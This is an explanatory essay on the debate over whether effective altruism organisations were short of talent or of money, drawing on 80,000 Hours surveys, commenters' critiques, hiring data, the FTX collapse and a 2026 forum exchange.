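The 2024 answers can be checked against one another. In a comment on *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Vasco Grilo compared a recruit's lifetime value with the difference in value between applicants for a post. By his calculation, a junior recruit would have to fill about 23 posts to provide that lifetime value, too many for one career. A senior recruit would have to fill 16, which would take about 160 years at the ten years Grilo assumed for each. Moss preferred to compare the recruit with an empty post, which gives about 7.5 junior posts on the published means, or a believable 22 years at three years each. If Grilo's comparison is the right one, the lifetime value might be too high, as he thought, or the difference between applicants too low.

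Moss was somewhat reassured that several forms of the question about the value of hires had produced high answers over the years. If those answers were misleading, he guessed that the cause was more likely something like social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, than difficulty or confusion. The repeated high answers are a fair argument against confusion caused by one particular wording. But if respondents placed a low value on extra money, their answers would also stay high when the wording changed. In the 2024 questions about filling a post, respondents were still asked how much compensation they would need, with no mention that they could give it away.

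### Better questions

The genie question, which 80,000 Hours drafted in 2019, would deal with several of these faults. Both of the genie's options are gains, and the money can go to any organisation, so the answer doesn't depend on how much use the respondent's own organisation has for more money. The question uses how good the last hire seemed during selection, before anyone knew how they would turn out. And because the genie creates the applicant, no other organisation loses a worker.

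80,000 Hours had not tested the question, and warned that the answers might be less reliable as it became more convoluted. The question also fits some career decisions badly. The genie's applicant would not otherwise exist, so the price includes all the useful work they later do elsewhere. A real applicant might do some of that work even after turning the job down.

Jon Behar, commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Recap*, wanted to drop the price question and any question involving genies. He suspected that people had trouble interpreting the answers because the question didn't match a decision anyone really makes. The question had already taken a lot of time to explain, and he asked who would act differently because of the results.

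Behar proposed asking organisations to rate from 1 to 5 how hard they found it to fill posts. He would also ask how their pay compared with what staff could earn on the open market, at other nonprofits and at other EA organisations, and whether higher salaries or more recruiting would help. On funding, he would ask how much they hoped to raise over one, three and five years, and how difficult their last fundraising round had been.

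Managers could answer most of this from experience, and outsiders could compare the pay with market wages. The fundraising answers would also help show where money was cheap to raise. But the answers wouldn't show how much good an employee does compared with a donation. An organisation may pay a modest salary to someone it very much wants to keep, particularly if that person cares more about the work than the money.

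The other plan, which 80,000 Hours mentioned in its 2018 report, was to interview fewer people and discuss their answers until they reached a view that was stable on reflection. An interviewer could catch misreadings and ask about management time or regranting, though people might well still overvalue their own staff out of pride. In 2024, Jessica wanted either working groups to consider the monetary questions or a survey that asked each question in several ways to test whether the answers agreed. Moss liked both ideas, but working groups would be costly and include fewer people, and extra questions would lengthen a survey that people already found too long.

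In its *Recap*, 80,000 Hours still took the prices as evidence that leaders thought recent hires were very valuable, plausibly more valuable than six-figure annual donations to the same organisations. But it advised job seekers, employers and funders not to rely on the precise amounts. For career decisions, it recommended looking instead at how much good the organisation does, how well the person fits the role, and what skills and other advantages they would gain for later jobs.

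## Whether the organisations were short of talent

Before it first surveyed the organisations in 2016, 80,000 Hours was already telling readers that effective altruism needed people more than money. In the 80,000 Hours article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd argued that the movement's habit of looking for things to fund had pushed too many people towards earning to give and too few towards building expertise.

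AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to fund safety research but didn't think there were enough talented researchers. Higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. He made exceptions for cash transfers to the very poor, which can absorb very large sums, and for campaigns against factory farming, which had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to employ them.

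Todd also expected money to grow faster than people, mainly because Open Philanthropy planned to expand. It did expand, and according to his later writing for 80,000 Hours, its grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017.

The leaders surveys seemed to confirm that the organisations were short of talent. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents in 2017 gave an average rating of 2.6 for how much a lack of talent held their organisations back, and 1.1 for a lack of funding. In 2018 the averages were 2.8 and 1.5, according to 80,000 Hours. The median rating for talent stayed at 3, but the median for funding rose from 1 to 2, which halved the gap between them. Many organisations also reported that neither constraint was severe.

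### What "talent-constrained" meant

An organisation could give itself a high talent rating for at least three reasons:

- Too few suitable people apply. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an explainer on the EA Forum, has an example of this.
- Plenty of able people apply, but hardly any have a rare skill that the organisation needs, such as the ability to lead a research group.
- Good candidates are available, but nobody has time to train and supervise them.

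The explainer *Talent vs. funding constraints* gives the example of two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has less than $1 million and can't afford to hire the good people who write to it.

Who should consider applying depends on what is scarce. If applicants in general are scarce, almost any capable person should consider it. If one skill is scarce, only people who have it or could learn it should. If managers are scarce, another capable junior applicant adds little, however much the organisation values the junior staff it already has.

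In 2015, Todd defined a cause as short of a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to their salary. This definition did not separate these cases. By 2018, 80,000 Hours was sometimes using a stricter test, which was whether someone who could take a reasonably important job at an organisation would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give.

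The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a researcher on a $60,000 salary would do as much good as $180,000 in donations. By the 2015 definition, the field is short of researchers, because the work is worth three times the salary. But a researcher who could donate $200,000 a year would do more good by earning to give, so by the stricter definition the field may not be short of researchers. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the stricter definition can also, oddly, make an organisation looking for a chief operating officer seem less talent-constrained than one looking for a community organiser, simply because good operating officers could earn more elsewhere.

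### High prices and few jobs

In October 2018, critics asked why organisations that priced hires so highly made so few of them. 80,000 Hours answered partly by pointing to the difference in value between past and future hires. It also said that the organisations had made something like 30 to 50 hires over the past year, more than it might seem, and gave further reasons for hiring slowly.

The organisations each had fewer than 30 staff, which limited how quickly they could train new people and build working relationships. Y Combinator, a programme for startups, had advised 80,000 Hours to hire slowly. An organisation of 20 people that limits its growth to 20% a year can add only four people in that year. Hiring a better person for one of those places may be very valuable, but the organisation would still turn away a fifth good applicant.

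Many managers also won't trust a newcomer with high-stakes work until after a long period of supervision. A bad hire can demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good ones. The senior staff who would run the hiring round may be needed for other work, such as making grants or meeting officials.

This explains how high prices and slow hiring can coexist, but most of these reasons would apply just as well if good applicants were plentiful, as critics noted. A commenter named Joel pointed out that organisations were calling themselves "talent constrained" when they couldn't use the talent available, although nobody would call an organisation "funding constrained" if it couldn't use more funding. He suggested "organizational capacity bottleneck" instead. Another commenter argued that if organisations had little room for more money or people, it hardly mattered which they preferred,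 and readers should put their efforts elsewhere.

Todd accepted that absorbing people was sometimes the main problem. In other cases, he said, the best applicant was much better than the next because the role needed a very unusual set of skills.

The 2019 leaders survey gives both sides some support. Its scale for talent ran from 1 to 5, and organisations were supposed to choose 1 if they could have hired many outstanding candidates but lacked the capacity to absorb them. If capacity had been the only problem, and respondents had followed the instructions, the ratings should have dropped, but they barely changed from 2018. Yet when respondents could name other constraints, they named management and onboarding far more often than anything else. One organisation could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better. Another said that learning to do new kinds of work,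 and training people for it, held it back much more than the supply of good candidates.

A lack of managers is also a lack of people with a particular skill. In 2018, 20 respondents said their organisation would need more management talent over the next five years, tied with operations at the top of the list. Four said the same of software developers and two of philosophers. Hiring an experienced manager can therefore create jobs for several junior people, whereas another junior applicant mostly adds to the competition for existing ones. Similarly, one commenter on the October post thought organisations would take nearly everyone who met the very high bar for senior roles, but would never have enough junior positions for all the talented candidates.

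### What happened when organisations hired

Some organisations did not see a shortage of talent. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), Peter Hurford wrote that he had no trouble finding junior staff for Rethink Charity, its research arm Rethink Priorities or the separate Charity Science, and was turning away strong senior applicants. Money, management capacity and a wish not to grow too quickly all limited him more than a lack of candidates did, and he would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Jon Behar said that money was overwhelmingly the constraint at The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving.

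Todd was surprised that Hurford didn't see larger differences between candidates, and guessed that Hurford should be pickier. Hurford replied that he did see large differences, but that many of the people he turned down would still have been well worth hiring.

A reader of 80,000 Hours later tried to check the claim against actual hiring rounds. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, written around early 2020, collected these examples:

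| Organisation | Applicants | Places filled or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, research analysts, 2018 | more than 100 with strong, well-matched CVs | 5 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018 | 66 in two weeks | 2 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme | about 2,000, up from 140 a year earlier | 15–20 |

Open Philanthropy interviewed 59 of its applicants and offered 17 of them a three-month trial. All three acceptance rates were about 5% or lower. The essay concluded that several organisations could find the people they needed, contrary to what 80,000 Hours had said.

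The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. In 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, Todd noted that application processes everywhere typically accept only 1–10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire would still reject most people. A low acceptance rate rules out a simple lack of applicants, but an employer searching for one rare skill would also have a low rate. The essay's writer later added a warning that the essay's use of "talent constrained" was "all over the place" in meaning.

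The essay did find a clear shortage of people with the rare skill needed for "disentanglement research", which means working out what the important questions are in a confused new field. Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in 2017 that AI policy research was largely held up by the lack of this work. He thought that until someone made progress on it, even extremely talented people could contribute little directly to the rest of the field. A further version of the essay, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, reported a similar shortage of entrepreneurs but no trouble finding researchers.

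A friend who reviewed the first essay raised a more basic objection. People normally speak of a shortage at a given price, as when nobody will sell onions at 10 rupees a kilo. The friend asked why organisations desperate for researchers didn't offer much higher salaries, and suggested that if they couldn't afford to, they were short of money.

80,000 Hours had put a version of this question to leaders in 2017. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10%, while total costs rose by about 30%, because existing staff would expect more too. Another thought the qualified people "just don't really exist". A third said the problem was learning to trust and train people, not a shortage of people who could eventually do the work. These are different problems, and each leader may have been right about their own organisation. Todd's arithmetic shows why raising pay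 is an expensive way to hire even when it works. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more person, that person costs it about twice the old salary.

### The people who applied

In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of the wider movement, 23% of those who answered a question about barriers to greater involvement said it was too hard to get an EA job, and 29% said too few jobs seemed a good fit. The survey found 607 people who had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one, and 207 who worked at one at the time. At 50 hires a year, the top of 80,000 Hours' 2018 estimate, hiring all 607 would take about 12 years. That estimate covered only the organisations 80,000 Hours surveyed, so the true wait would be shorter, but more people were also starting to seek these jobs.

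The same survey suggests which skills were scarce. Of the 1,206 people who described their experience, 27% had at least three years in software engineering, a skill leaders reported little need for. Only 13 people, about 1%, had that much experience in technical AI safety.

In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous applicant reported applying for 20 positions in 12 months without receiving an offer. After so many rejections, talk of a talent shortage seemed to the applicant to carry an unspoken addition: "we meant capable people. Not you." The applicant said they would have chosen positions more carefully and looked at other careers sooner if they had known the odds.

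Critics had predicted this in October 2018. One imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that EA organisations need good people, leaves a promising career and becomes a "perennial applicant". Others worried that rejected applicants would drift away from the movement, or see a useful job in government as a failure.

A commenter known as AGB had once assumed that runners-up would find good work, but now thought they would more likely than not spend a long time unemployed, or keep their day job and donate modestly. If so, the successful applicant does not free a runner-up to do useful work elsewhere, and hiring someone new does less good than it seems.

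Todd worried about putting off the wrong people, because 80,000 Hours had seen people skip these jobs on the assumption that the competition was too strong, then do very well when an organisation found them later. Denise Melchin asked how much better the top hire would be if the number of applicants doubled, given the time everyone else would waste. If ability follows a normal distribution and employers can measure it perfectly, going from 100 applicants to 200 raises the expected ability of the best applicant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That may be worthwhile for a senior post where small differences matter a lot, but real selection is much less accurate, and a hundred more people have to apply.

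In November 2018, 80,000 Hours largely stopped claiming a general shortage of talent. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* said that fields rarely lack talent as such and that it was clearer to name the skills they need. For AI, 80,000 Hours listed machine-learning researchers who understood safety, people who could run small nonprofits or academic institutes, researchers who could do disentanglement work, and policy experts who could take influential government jobs. Many of these roles were outside EA organisations, in universities, companies and government.

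It also warned that shortages could end quickly, so someone who spent five years acquiring a scarce skill might find it was no longer scarce. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart. 80,000 Hours still advised people who might suit the jobs it prioritised to try for them before earning to give, as long as they kept a good backup plan. In April 2019 it added notices to the 2015 article and the survey reports, saying they might mislead anyone who didn't also read the clarification.

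### More money, then less

In 2021 Todd returned to the balance of money and people in an estimate for 80,000 Hours. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015, and that the movement had about 7,400 active members and was giving away only around $420 million a year. Much of the new money was the fortune Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd called his figures extremely rough and warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value.

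He also said he would typically prefer one more person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant or operations specialist, to an extra donor giving between $400,000 and $4 million a year. For someone able to run large projects, evaluate grants or find new ways to spend money well, he put the equivalent donation at more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. The lowest of these figures is well above the $150,000 a year implied by the 2018 median for a junior hire, but they are one person's judgements, and he said they varied hugely with fit.

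Even then, there were too few jobs for the people who wanted them. From a quick count of vacancies, Todd estimated that about 240 suitable roles opened each year in the areas 80,000 Hours recommended most, while perhaps 1,000 early-career community members were looking for such work. He explained that the number of leaders able to create supporting roles limited how many of those roles there were. Flynn had seen the same pattern in AI policy. More money doesn't remove this limit unless it produces more leaders.

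FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Todd's figures imply that it had made up more than a third of the $46 billion. He had illustrated the surplus of money with a simple model in which $50 billion yields $1 billion a year and employing 30% of 7,500 people costs $225 million, leaving $775 million. Without FTX's share, the same model leaves a little over $400 million, still more than three times his figure of $125 million for 2015. On these rough numbers, the collapse about halved the surplus. It probably hurt some organisations much more than others, since one donor's surplus doesn't help a group that relied on another donor.

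The loss of funding should have lowered the price of a hire, because each remaining dollar could do more good. The 2024 survey can't show whether the price fell, because its questions were too different from those asked in 2018.

### The argument in 2026

Nick (February 2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why strong candidates still struggled to find roles. Each new post on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Nick also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were urgent and many organisations had money.

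Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills a role needs, or enough background in effective altruism or AI safety. And organisations may not have the management capacity to take on more people, even if a problem needs more people. He added that many useful jobs are outside EA organisations.

Nick replied that technology companies had hired aggressively during the Covid pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, as organisations do when they urgently need staff. Many of those companies laid off thousands of workers soon afterwards, so the comparison also supports Barnes's caution. Nick's other point is harder to answer. He asked why, if managers are the bottleneck and money is available, organisations don't spend more of it on middle managers, onboarding and training.

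Ula Zarosa, who has worked at several EA charities, answered that the movement had little experience of managing people or expanding organisations while keeping them cost-effective, and was learning slowly. Alex Parry suspected that organisations were making the shortage worse by giving too much weight to experience within EA and too little to management experience elsewhere. If he is right, some of the managers organisations need are already applying. His evidence is anecdotal, drawn from many conversations with mid-career professionals, but an organisation could test the idea by interviewing a few of the experienced outsiders it would normally screen out.

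Nobody in the exchange claimed that organisations lacked applicants, and nobody gave figures for AI safety funding or unfilled posts. Much of the anger was about advertising. Ebenezer Dukakis compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. He wrote that the restaurant could keep advertising but should say that only the first 50 will be served. Zarosa doubted that anyone could give such a warning without putting off the rare people the charities need. 80,000 Hours had suggested one form of warning in 2018, when it proposed that organisations publish how many people apply for each job.
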